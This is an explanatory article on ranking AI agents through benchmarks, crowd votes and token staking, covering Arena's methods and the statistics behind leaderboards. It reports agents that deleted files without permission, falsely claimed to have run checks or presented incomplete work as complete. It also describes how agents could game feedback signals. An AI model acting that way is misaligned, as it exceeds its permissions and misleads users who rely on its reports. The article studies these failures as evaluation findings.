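# Crowdsourced voting and token staking as ways to evaluate AI agents, and how they fail

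## Three ways of judging an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software and tools that let it carry out a task in many steps. It can search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. There are three main ways to judge how good an agent is. The oldest is to give every agent the same tests. Another is to show users the work of two agents and let them vote for the better one. The newest is to have people stake digital tokens on the agents they think are best and reward those who turn out to be right.

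Developers advertise the resulting rankings, and The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) notes that every new release now comes with a list of metrics. Buyers use these rankings to choose among competing models and agents, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). When an OpenAI model took second place in 2025 on Arena, the largest public voting platform for AI models, the software developer Simon Willison cited this as the reason the update was worth knowing about.

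### The agent and its harness

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop with one mechanic wants a small booking website. Customers should be able to pick a free half-hour slot, leave a name and phone number and get a confirmation, and she should be able to see the day's bookings. A chatbot would reply with advice or with code for her to paste. An agent would plan the site, write the files and start it on a test machine. If the calendar didn't load, the agent would edit a file, try again and give her a link once the site worked. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* gives a small business website as a typical job for an agent. In one week of 2026, Arena counted about 160,000 agent tasks on its platform, with an average of 16 or 17 tool uses per session.

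The model itself only receives and produces text. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory, handles the rest. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness *h* as three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*, which run in a loop. At step *t*, the state *s* contains the history so far, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. *C* selects which text from that state the model will see. The model *m* responds with an action. *U* carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state. *T* determines whether to stop or continue. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*). In the repair shop's case, *C* determines whether the model sees the whole error log or only the last ten lines, and *T* determines whether the agent gives up after three failed repairs or thirty.

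Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's success comes from the harness. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a test of coding agents by Zheng and colleagues that kept the prompt, budget and grading the same. Changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points, and changing the model moved them by 29.4. *How good is your harness?* reached a similar conclusion from scores on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. But Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks and found that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses. The results may differ partly because each group tested different harnesses, and a single poor harness widens the range of scores.

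There is less doubt that the harness affects cost. In Vats and Golev's runs, one harness could use up to 40 times as much text per solved task as another with the same model. (Developers measure and bill this text in "tokens", which are fragments of words and unrelated to the tokens that people stake.) In September 2026, Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness and also found large cost differences between combinations with similar success rates. A ranking that lists only model names therefore omits the harness, which can greatly affect what the shop's owner pays.

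### What "good" can mean

She could mean at least four things by a good agent. The first is that it finished the job, so the site takes bookings and never double-books a slot. She might also mean that she likes the result, which depends on the colours and wording as well as the bookings. She certainly expects that the agent did nothing forbidden along the way, such as deleting her old price list or leaving customers' phone numbers where any visitor can read them. Finally, she wants the bill to be small.

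An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, so anyone who publishes a single ranking has to decide how to combine them. Arena's ranking of agents is an example. It does not use pairwise votes. Each session gets a randomly drawn model, and Arena compares how the sessions turn out. In the first version, from 2026, it averaged five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
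- whether the user's messages held more praise than complaint;
- whether the agent's fixes satisfied the user after a correction;
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use a tool that does not exist.

The first three of these rest on the user's reaction, so an agent that pleases people gains more from that average than one that works cleanly. Cost was not among the five. Arena calculated it separately and found that some models with lower list prices were more expensive in practice, because they took more steps or because users needed more turns to get what they wanted. (Arena revised the measures in November 2026.)

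That first list also left out forbidden actions. In October 2026 Arena published a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. The second failure is more awkward for the repair shop, because if the agent reports that it has tested for double bookings, the owner has little reason to test for them herself.

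### The booking site in a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks, chosen in advance, with the same grading rule for every system. For a chat model, it can be just sample prompts and their correct answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Testing an agent requires more components, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published terms for them. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a *trial*. A *grader* is logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance, and it may contain several checks. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial.

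A benchmark task for the repair shop might consist of the owner's four sentences and a folder containing only a copy of her price list. After the agent stops, a script books Tuesday at ten and checks that the booking is in the database. It then sends two simultaneous requests for one slot and checks that exactly one succeeds. It also checks that the site refuses a request for the customer list without a password, and that the price list matches the original. Because a model's output varies between runs, the tester might run ten trials. If all four checks pass in seven of them, the agent scores 70% on this task. Its benchmark score is its average over many tasks.

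Anyone can repeat such a test, and it catches the double booking that a visitor to the site would probably miss. But it catches only the problems its author thought to check for. None of the four checks detects an ugly calendar or a confirm button that slides off the edge of a phone screen. A check can also define success incorrectly. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. An agent could similarly fail this test if it put the second customer on a waiting list and the script counted the reply as a second booking.

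### The booking site in a blind vote

A vote here means a user's choice of the better of two outputs. In a blind pairwise vote, the platform hides who made each output until the user has chosen, so that a famous name cannot sway the choice. Arena has run Code Arena, a service of this kind for web applications, since November 2025.

In Arena's procedure, the owner submits her request to two models. Both create and edit files with the same kinds of tools, and Arena logs every action. She can then click through two live booking sites. Voters judge functionality (whether the site does what it should), usability (whether it is clear and responsive), fidelity (whether it is what the user asked for), design and taste. Arena stores each vote with the model version and response time. A statistical method, most often the Bradley-Terry model, turns many thousands of votes into one score per system,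 which Arena publishes with a margin of error.

Other platforms compare whole agents with each other. On SWE-Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena*, the user gives a coding task to two anonymous agents in identical, isolated environments, sees the changes each made to the code, and can send both follow-up requests before voting.

The owner finds the sliding confirm button in about ten seconds, while the script would never find it. She also brings her own request, whereas the tasks in a fixed benchmark stay the same, so developers can prepare for them. But she casts only one vote, which has to cover every aspect of a site. Suppose she makes a single booking on each site and votes for the first because she likes its calendar. If that site accepts two customers for the same slot, she will find out only long after her vote has been counted in the ranking.

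### The booking site as something to stake on

In the third method, people other than the customer judge the agents and stake money or tokens on their judgements. A *token* here is a unit of digital value issued by a project. People can hold and transfer tokens, and can usually buy and sell them at a price that moves with demand. A *stake* is money or tokens that someone locks up to back a judgement. The owner cannot spend the stake while it is locked, and afterwards it can earn a reward or be lost.

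Suppose an organiser invites five agents to build the booking site by Friday. During the week, onlookers stake a total of 1,000 tokens: 400 on the first agent, 250 on the second, 200 on the third, 100 on the fourth and 50 on the fifth. These amounts rank the agents, and anyone can see the ranking before the contest ends. On Friday the second agent wins. Under a simple rule, its backers get their stakes back and divide the other 750 tokens in proportion to what each staked. Someone who staked 25 tokens on it, a tenth of the 250, receives 25 + 75 = 100.

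The payout is four times the stake, so backing the second entrant is worthwhile for anyone who thinks its chance of winning is better than one in four. An onlooker who has tried that agent and knows it is good has a reason to add tokens, which moves it up the ranking, while one who knows nothing about it has a reason to stay out. The main attraction of staking is that it creates these incentives, which free voting does not.

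The rule doesn't specify how the organiser determines on Friday that the second entrant has won. A script, a panel of judges or a vote of users could decide. A stake is a forecast of that decision, so it cannot be more reliable than the decision itself, which determines who gets paid. Projects also use the word "stake" more loosely. Recall, which like Bittensor uses a token in ranking AI systems, has a staking programme that rewards holders for committing their tokens for longer. That sort of stake isn't a judgement about any agent.

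Most such projects run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and extend by a common rule, so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. In a staking contest, this makes the record public, so anyone can see which account staked how much and when, though not who is behind the account. Payment can also be automatic, because a program stored on the ledger can hold the stakes and release them when it receives the result. Someone has to supply that result, because the ledger contains no information about whether, for example, a booking site works.

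Voting and staking are both forms of *curation*, the selection and ranking of entries on behalf of others. The owner of the repair shop has no time to try thirty agents, so she looks at the top three on somebody's list. Each voter's choice normally counts the same, but with staking, influence grows with the amount staked, so one person with 400 tokens has as much influence as forty people with ten each.

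### Arena, from student project to company

Much of what is known about ranking AI by crowd vote comes from Arena, which began in 2023 as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. It started at LMSYS, a research collective, and moved to its own website, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSys, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By April 2025 Arena had collected about 3 million votes on more than 400 public models and run over 300 pre-release tests of models. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* lists OpenAI among the developers that used Arena for pre-release testing.

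The project became a company in the spring of 2025 and raised $100 million that May. It then grew much faster. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, from January 2026, reports 50 million votes since the May funding. Later that month the company renamed itself Arena, explaining that the platform had outgrown the "LM", which stood for language model. The company sells evaluations to some of the same developers whose models it ranks.

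Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026). On the same day, Constantin (2026) put the number of votes at just over 10 million in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, but the company had already reported several times that number by January. By Arena's figures, there is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so the rankings reflect only the minority of cases in which a user chose to vote. Not all of the votes concern agents. They include choices between working websites, but also between chat answers, pictures and videos, which a user can take in at a glance.

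## How votes become a ranking, and when a crowd is right

Anyone who picks a system because it is at the top of a voting leaderboard relies on an argument with five premises:

1. Voters judge the relevant quality better than chance. Of two booking sites, they pick the better one more than half of the time.
2. Their errors are independent. If one voter picks the worse site, the next voter is no more likely to do so.
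3. They vote sincerely, for the output they think better.
4. The platform samples entrants and tasks fairly. Developers enter on equal terms, and the requests resemble those of the people who will use the ranking.
5. The arithmetic recovers the true order from the votes.

If one of these fails, collecting more votes of the same kind does not repair the ranking.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 why a crowd might know more than its members. Suppose that n voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. If n is odd, then

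P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways in which exactly k of the n voters can be right.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of the 101 are right, and the number usually stays within about five of that, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right in only about 2% of cases. When most users can't see a fault, such as a double booking, each may well be right less than half the time, and then a large crowd does worse than a single user.

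Adding voters does not correct errors that they share. Suppose that on seven jobs out of ten, users pick the better booking site 75% of the time. On the other three, the worse site has a prettier calendar and a hidden fault, so users are right only 25% of the time. The average voter is still right 60% of the time. But a majority of 101 voters is now right on only about 70% of jobs instead of 98%, and a million voters would do no better, because the crowd gets nearly all of the ordinary jobs right and nearly all of the deceptive ones wrong.

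Statisticians express the loss as a smaller effective number of voters. If the errors of any two voters have correlation r, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the effective number never exceeds ten, however large the crowd.

Arena's design avoids some of this. The theorem describes many people judging the same pair of outputs, but each Arena user brings a different request, so one deceptive calendar affects only one vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founding paper, presents this variety of requests as a strength. According to its *FAQ*, Arena also counts only blind votes, which removes one source of shared error. Neither measure helps if a system regularly produces attractive pages with hidden faults, because voters will tend to err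 in the same direction even on different requests.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The platform has to turn votes into scores that account for the strength of each system's opponents, because simply counting wins would favour a system that happened to meet weak ones. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to do this in 1952, and Arena adopted it in December 2023.

Suppose that every system has a strength, a positive number, and that the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. If A is 1.5 times as strong as B, it wins three votes for every two that B wins, which is 60%. Leaderboards convert strengths into scores on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. If a and b are the scores of A and B, then

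P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Arena multiplies and shifts its raw results to put them in the range of chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe this step as purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

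Nobody knows the scores beforehand, so the platform works backwards from the votes. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded vote. Multiplying all these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record:

L = the product, over all pairs i and j, of P(i beats j)^(wins of i over j) × P(j beats i)^(wins of j over i).

A computer adjusts the scores until L is as large as possible. At that point, each system's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

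The model can also compare systems that have never been matched directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Arena depends heavily on such inferences. Its text board of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs. Spread evenly, the board's 9.2 million votes would give each pair only about a hundred.

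LMArena released the program that does this for Arena's leaderboards as Arena-Rank, an open-source package that fits the Bradley-Terry model, corrects the weight of models with fewer battles and calculates margins of error. The package can also add terms for other influences on votes, and Arena uses one for style control, its correction for length and formatting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two more terms in May 2026. One accounts for a bias towards the left-hand answer, and the other for an advantage of models made by the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

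Angelopoulos and colleagues also extended the formula to systems with several parts. An agent's score is the sum of separate scores for its model, tools and framework, so votes on whole agents can show how much each part contributes. But the sum cannot account for a harness that works better with one model than another, as some did on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Separate scores for model and harness can therefore mislead a buyer who wants to combine the best of each.

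### Elo's running updates

Before December 2023 Arena used Elo ratings, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Elo uses the same formula for the probability of a win but reaches its scores one game at a time. After each game, a player's new score is

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move the score.

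Suppose systems A and B both start at 1,500 points, with K at 32. If A wins the first vote, it rises to 1,516 and B falls to 1,484. The formula now gives A a 54.6% chance of winning, so if B wins the next vote, A loses 17.5 points and ends at 1,498.5, about three points behind B. If the same two votes had arrived in the opposite order, A would have finished about three points ahead. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't depend on the order of the votes, so it gives the two systems equal scores when each has one win.

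Giving recent games extra weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a released AI model normally stays the same. Arena also has a record of every vote and can fit them all together, as it explained when it made the change. Before then, it shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the resulting Elo scores. This made the scores more stable but the margins of error too wide. In the mathematical account by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a running score never settles, while the batch fit approaches the true score if a fixed one exists.

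That condition can fail, because companies sometimes change a hosted model without notice. Arena used to pool votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it switched methods, it began to list versions of the same product separately, and these two scored 1,201 and 1,152 points. An agent can change in more ways than a model can, because a developer may alter its harness while the model inside keeps the same name.

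### What a lead of 11 points means

On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,539 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). For a gap of 11 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) = 0.516, so about 516 of 1,000 users who compared the two directly would prefer Carbon.

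A platform needs many votes to detect such a small difference. When two systems are nearly equal, the 95% margin of error on a vote share is about 0.98/√n for n votes. Carbon's expected share is 1.58 percentage points above one half. The margin shrinks to that size when n = (0.98/0.0158)², or about 3,800 direct votes between the two models. About 50 votes are enough to detect a lead of 100 rating points.

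The gap also depends on the board and the day. DeFi Rate's scores probably come from the board without style control, since the betting markets it covers use that one. On the default board, Arena (2026) had Carbon 5 points ahead of Argon on 18 November and 7 points ahead on 22 November. A 7-point lead means a win rate of 51.0% and takes about 9,500 direct votes to confirm, while a 5-point lead takes about 18,500.

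A model's score is based on votes against all its opponents, and the platform reports a confidence interval around it. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws votes at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it has a new record of the same size. It fits the scores to the new record and repeats the whole process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the model's resulting scores. Arena used this method at first, but Arena-Rank now calculates the intervals directly from a formula.

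On an earlier version of the text board, Arena gave the leader 1,526 ± 7 points from 10,083 votes and the runner-up 1,516 ± 7 from 10,322. The two intervals overlap, so either model might be the better one. Arena expresses this uncertainty as a *rank spread*, the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. It calculates the best rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. The leader's spread was 1 to 2, and the runner-up's was 1 to 4.

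These intervals measure only the random variation in which votes came in. They don't account for incompetent or insincere voters, or for an unfair sample. If every voter shares a bias, more votes narrow the interval around the wrong score.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A reader who chooses the top model expects it to do best on similar but not identical work, as MIT News points out. That expectation is shaky if first place depends on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) from MIT and IBM looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes the leader.

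Testing every combination of votes is impractical, since 57,477 votes already form about 1.65 billion pairs. The group's method starts with two systems that have close scores. For each vote, a linear approximation estimates how much removing it would change the gap between those scores. The program deletes the most influential votes, up to a set limit, then fits the Bradley-Terry model again and checks whether the order has flipped. Because this second fit is exact, every flip the group reports is real, although the method may miss other small sets of votes that would also flip the order. For about 50,000 votes, the check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

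In an older set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In both of the votes that decided first place, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets matter more because each vote changes a score in proportion to how unexpected the result was. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal would.

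Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other platforms and on two sports:

| Data | Judged by | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
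| Search Arena (web search) | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the sturdiest of the AI rankings, uses 80 carefully written multi-turn questions, and its human judges were experts. Huang and colleagues suggest that both features help. The table gives stronger evidence for the questions than for the experts, because MT-bench was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge, while Chatbot Arena was fragile with both human and AI judges. MT-bench also compared only six models. The top two models in a small, varied field are likely to be further apart than the top two in a crowded one, and Huang and colleagues found that how easily the order flips depends largely on the size of that gap.

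The basketball result suggests that rankings are fragile wherever the two best competitors are almost equal, and that this has little to do with crowds or AI. The study describes a worst case, since chance is unlikely to remove exactly the two votes whose loss does the most damage. Still, the usual confidence intervals do not fully guard against this fragility. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards on which one model was clearly ahead, even allowing for its confidence interval, but lost that clear lead after a small share of the votes was removed.

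The percentages also make large boards look more fragile than they are, because most of their votes don't involve either of the top two. Suppose a leader is 11 points ahead and appears in 10,000 votes, against opponents about as strong as the runner-up. Deleting about 320 of its wins would erase the lead. That is about 3% of the leader's votes but only 0.003% of all votes on a board with 9.2 million.

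Huang and colleagues recommend making rankings more robust by asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that distinguish between good models, and checking the quality of votes. Some requests on Chatbot Arena, such as those for poems or film recommendations, depend so much on taste that they do little to distinguish between the best models.

### Four rating methods on the same votes

The scores also depend on the method that produces them. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2024) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko refines Elo by adding a measure of each score's uncertainty, which shrinks as the player completes more games. In the Markov chain method, simulated walkers move at random between systems but tend to move towards the winner of each match. The system where they spend the most time ranks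 first.

The group used two sets of votes. One, from Chatbot Arena, covered 244,978 matches between 57 models, some of which had more than 30,000 matches and others fewer than 1,000. The other, SLAM, came from a controlled test in which each of 11 models had between 501 and 529 matches.

One measure was whether a ranking kept three models in order when most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. To test how well each method predicted votes, the group fitted it to three quarters of them and compared its expected wins with the actual wins in the remaining quarter, on a scale from 0 to 1.

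| Method | Trios kept in order, Arena | Trios kept in order, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

No method was best on both measures. Elo predicted the Arena votes best, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its results vary with K and with the order of the votes. Two Elo runs on the SLAM data, each averaged over 10,000 random vote orders, still ranked some models differently. For large and uneven data they recommend Glicko, which is slow to promote a model with few matches. For small controlled tests, or large ones with evenly spread matches, they prefer Bradley-Terry, which has no settings to tune.

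Their main complaint about Bradley-Terry is that it can overrate a newcomer with a short run of wins. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Jason Mars, one of the group, compares such a newcomer to an unknown player who beats a grandmaster but is not necessarily the best. Arena's confidence intervals partly show this risk, since a model with few votes gets a wide one. LMArena later introduced the reweighting in Arena-Rank.

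The choice of formula hardly mattered on the SLAM data, where matches were spread evenly across systems. The Bradley-Terry and Glicko rankings had a correlation of 0.99 there, against 0.81 on the Arena data. A platform therefore gains more certainty about the order by giving every system a similar number of matches than by changing its formula.

### Preferences that run in a circle

All four methods rank the systems in a single order, but voters' combined preferences may not fit one. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, build booking sites. A third of the users care most about looks and rank them A, B, C. Another third care most about ease of use on a phone and rank them B, C, A. The rest care most about extra features and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Statisticians call such preferences *intransitive*. The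 cycle appears when the platform adds up the votes, even though each user's own ranking is consistent.

No set of scores can represent this. A two-thirds majority means odds of 2 to 1, or a lead of about 120 points. A would have to be 120 points above B, and B 120 points above C, which puts A 240 points above C. But C beats A by the same majority, so A would also have to be 120 points below C. If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. The owner of the repair shop, choosing between A and B, would see a tie however many votes came in, even though two thirds of users prefer A.

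If some pairs meet more often than others, the schedule determines the order. Suppose the platform matches A with B twice as often as each of the other two pairs. B is the opponent A does best against, so the fit places A about 23 points above C and 47 above B, though no voter has changed their mind.

Circles are more likely when systems differ in several qualities and users weigh those qualities differently, which fairly describes agents and their users. However, Daynauth and colleagues studied two sets of votes on AI models and found no more inconsistency than chance could explain. A single score for each model therefore seems a reasonable summary of those votes.

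## What a user can judge about an agent's work

The first premise is that voters pick the better of two systems more than half the time. Someone comparing two poems can read both in full. An agent's work also includes everything it did to files, databases and other programs, but most users look only at the finished product and the agent's report on it.

For the repair shop's booking site, the split looks like this:

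| Part of the work | What the owner sees before she votes | How she could find a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, wording, confirm button | all of it | look at the site on a phone |
| Taking a booking | all of it, if she makes one | make a booking |
| Double bookings | nothing | send two requests for one slot at the same moment |
| Privacy of phone numbers | nothing | ask the site for the customer list without a password |
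| Her old price list | nothing | open the folder |
| The agent's claim that it tested the site | the claim | read the record of its commands |

A hidden fault changes the result of a vote only if enough users test for it. Suppose that one of two booking sites double-books, but 60% of users prefer its calendar's looks. Users who try two bookings at once vote for the sound site, and everyone else votes on looks. If one user in ten runs the test, the sound site gets 10% of the votes from testers and 36% from the others, and loses with 46%. It ties only if one user in six runs the test.

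Few users could check everything an agent does. In one week of 2026, agents on Arena wrote 40.3 million lines of code, or about 1,000 per coding session, and issued about 936,000 commands to their test machines. In 8% of recent sessions, the model was reading at least a million tokens by the final turn, the length of several novels. The share of the work that users can't see is also growing. In July 2026 Arena extended Code Arena to sites with databases, logins and outside services, and the worst faults in these sites don't show on the page.

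The tone of an agent's report is a poor substitute for checking its work. Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a multi-part request, and that those that fall short typically leave one part incomplete. Less often, but more seriously, an agent presents the incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". Agents that push back against a user mostly sound firm but give way under further pressure, so a confident tone isn't good evidence that the agent is right.

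### Votes on searches, code and computer use

Several research groups have collected votes on work that resembles an agent's. Search Arena covers models that search the web before they answer. Miroyan and colleagues, who published its data in 2025, gathered more than 24,000 paired conversations and about 12,000 votes. Users favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. A citation is easy to see, but checking it means opening the page and looking for the relevant sentence. Most voters evidently took the presence of a source as a sign of quality, and a developer could exploit that by adding more links. (Arena has since added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.)

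Copilot Arena, which Chi and colleagues described in 2025, collected votes inside a code editor by showing programmers two completions from different models as they typed and letting them keep one. The platform served over 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models and recorded over 11,000 choices. These voters were well placed to judge, since they knew their projects and would have to work with the code they picked. But they chose before the code ran, when a subtle bug is hard to spot. Their preferences were similar across programming languages but varied considerably with the type of task, so a model's overall score may be a poor measure of how well it does a particular kind of task.

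Zhuo and colleagues tried to remove the first of these handicaps with BigCodeArena (2025), which runs the code from both models and lets the user try the results before voting. It collected over 14,000 conversations with 10 models, including more than 4,700 with a usable vote. The group also had AI models predict the votes, and most did better when they were given the results of running the code as well as the code itself. Users who can run a program seem to base their votes partly on how it behaves, as the premise requires.

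*Computer Agent Arena* comes closest of these studies to evaluating the work of a full agent. Users compared agents that operate a computer through its screen, casting 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The tasks included vague instructions and work across several applications. Users' preferences depended mainly on whether the agent got the task right, which is the best evidence here that voters are competent, at least where success shows on the screen. Users also favored agents that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when overall task completion was comparable. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that notices its errors is easier to trust. But it also means that an agent that makes a mistake and visibly fixes it can beat one that quietly reaches the same result.

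### How Arena ranks agents without pairwise votes

Arena dropped the blind pairwise vote for its first ranking of agents, released in June 2026. According to Arena's help page, a user of Agent Mode works with one agent in a long conversation, sometimes over hundreds of turns. A pairwise vote would require the user to supervise two such jobs at once.

Arena calls its alternative "causal tracing". It works in five steps:

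1. A user starts a session, and Arena randomly draws the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The user does not learn which model it is, even after giving feedback.
2. The agent does the job, and Arena records the user's messages and clicks, the agent's commands and the responses of the test machine.
3. Arena turns this record into an outcome for each of several signals.
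4. For each signal, it compares a model's average outcome with the average across all models.
5. It averages the differences over the signals. The result is the model's "net improvement".

Arena scored the five signals of the June version as follows:

| Signal | How Arena scored it | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | user |
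| Praise vs. complaint | success if messages of explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | user |
| Steerability | success if the user accepted the fix after a correction, failure if the user rejected it or gave up | user |
| Bash recovery | number of further commands until one ran without error, with a penalty for giving up | test machine |
| Tool hallucination | failure if the agent called a tool that does not exist | test machine |

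(Bash is a program through which the agent types commands to the machine.)

Assigning models at random makes the comparison fair. If users picked the model themselves, those with the hardest jobs might choose the strongest one, which would lower its success rate. With random assignment, every model gets the same mix of jobs and users on average, so a lasting difference in outcomes must come from the model.

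Let Y be the outcome of a session for one signal, and M the number of models. When Arena gives every model equal weight in the baseline, as it typically does, the effect of model m is

effect(m) = E[Y | m] − (1/M) × Σ E[Y | j], summed over all models j,

where E[Y | j] is the expected outcome when model j runs the session. To estimate this from recorded sessions, Arena has to allow for the fact that it may draw some models more often than others. If it draws model j with probability p(j), each session run by j gets the weight w = 1 / (M × p(j)), and

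estimate(m) = average of Y over m's sessions − (Σ w × Y) / (Σ w), with both sums over all sessions.

Suppose Arena draws model A for half of 400 sessions and models B and C for a quarter each. Users confirm success in 140 of A's 200 sessions (70%), 60 of B's 100 (60%) and 50 of C's 100 (50%). The plain average over all sessions is 62.5%, which is too high because A ran half of them. Weighting A's sessions by 2/3 and the others by 4/3 gives an average of 60%. Relative to that average, the effects are +10 points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. The 95% margin of error on A's figure is about 6 points, so 400 sessions are enough to show that A is above average. If A's effects on the other four signals are +4, −2, +1 and +2, its net improvement is (10 + 4 − 2 + 1 + 2)/5 = +3.

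A model's score depends on the other models it is compared with. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 80%, the average rises to 65% and A's effect on this signal falls to +5, although A works as before. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight to keep the ranking current as models join and the mix of sessions changes.

Random assignment makes the sessions comparable, but it can't guarantee that users give feedback in the same way. Suppose two models each satisfy 60 users out of 100, all of whom click "approve". Half of the first model's 40 disappointed users leave without clicking anything, while all 40 of the second model's click "disapprove". Among the users who clicked, the first model has a success rate of 75% and the second 60%. An agent could gain this advantage by making failure look like the user's fault, or by being so slow that unhappy users leave. A smaller problem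 is that the system may switch to another model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken, as Arena notes. The outcome of such a session can't be attributed to one randomly drawn model.

The same method could rank harnesses, tools or written instructions, because Arena can also pick those at random, but so far it ranks only orchestrators. A buyer who runs the same model in another harness can't assume that the results will carry over, especially the cost. In September, Arena's study *HarnessTax* found cost differences when coding models were run in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. A user who sees only the finished site can't see those differences. Arena added the cost per task to its agent leaderboard in August 2026, along with separate results for different kinds of work.

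### Repairs to the signals

Within four months, Arena found that two of its five signals rewarded the wrong behavior. The old Steerability signal scored only turns in which a user had just corrected the agent. Arena acknowledged on 30 September that this gave models that made many mistakes more chances to pass and gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time.

Suppose one agent makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and repairs 1 of them, while another makes 30 and repairs 24. The old signal would score the first agent 50% and the second 80%, although the first was right immediately in 98 turns and the second in 70. The flaw also undid much of the benefit of random assignment, because models receive the same mix of jobs but fail on different ones. A strong model fails mainly on hard jobs, where repairs are difficult too, so the old signal compared its repairs with weaker models'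 repairs on jobs that were often easier. Since the revision, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, and it counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves immediately.

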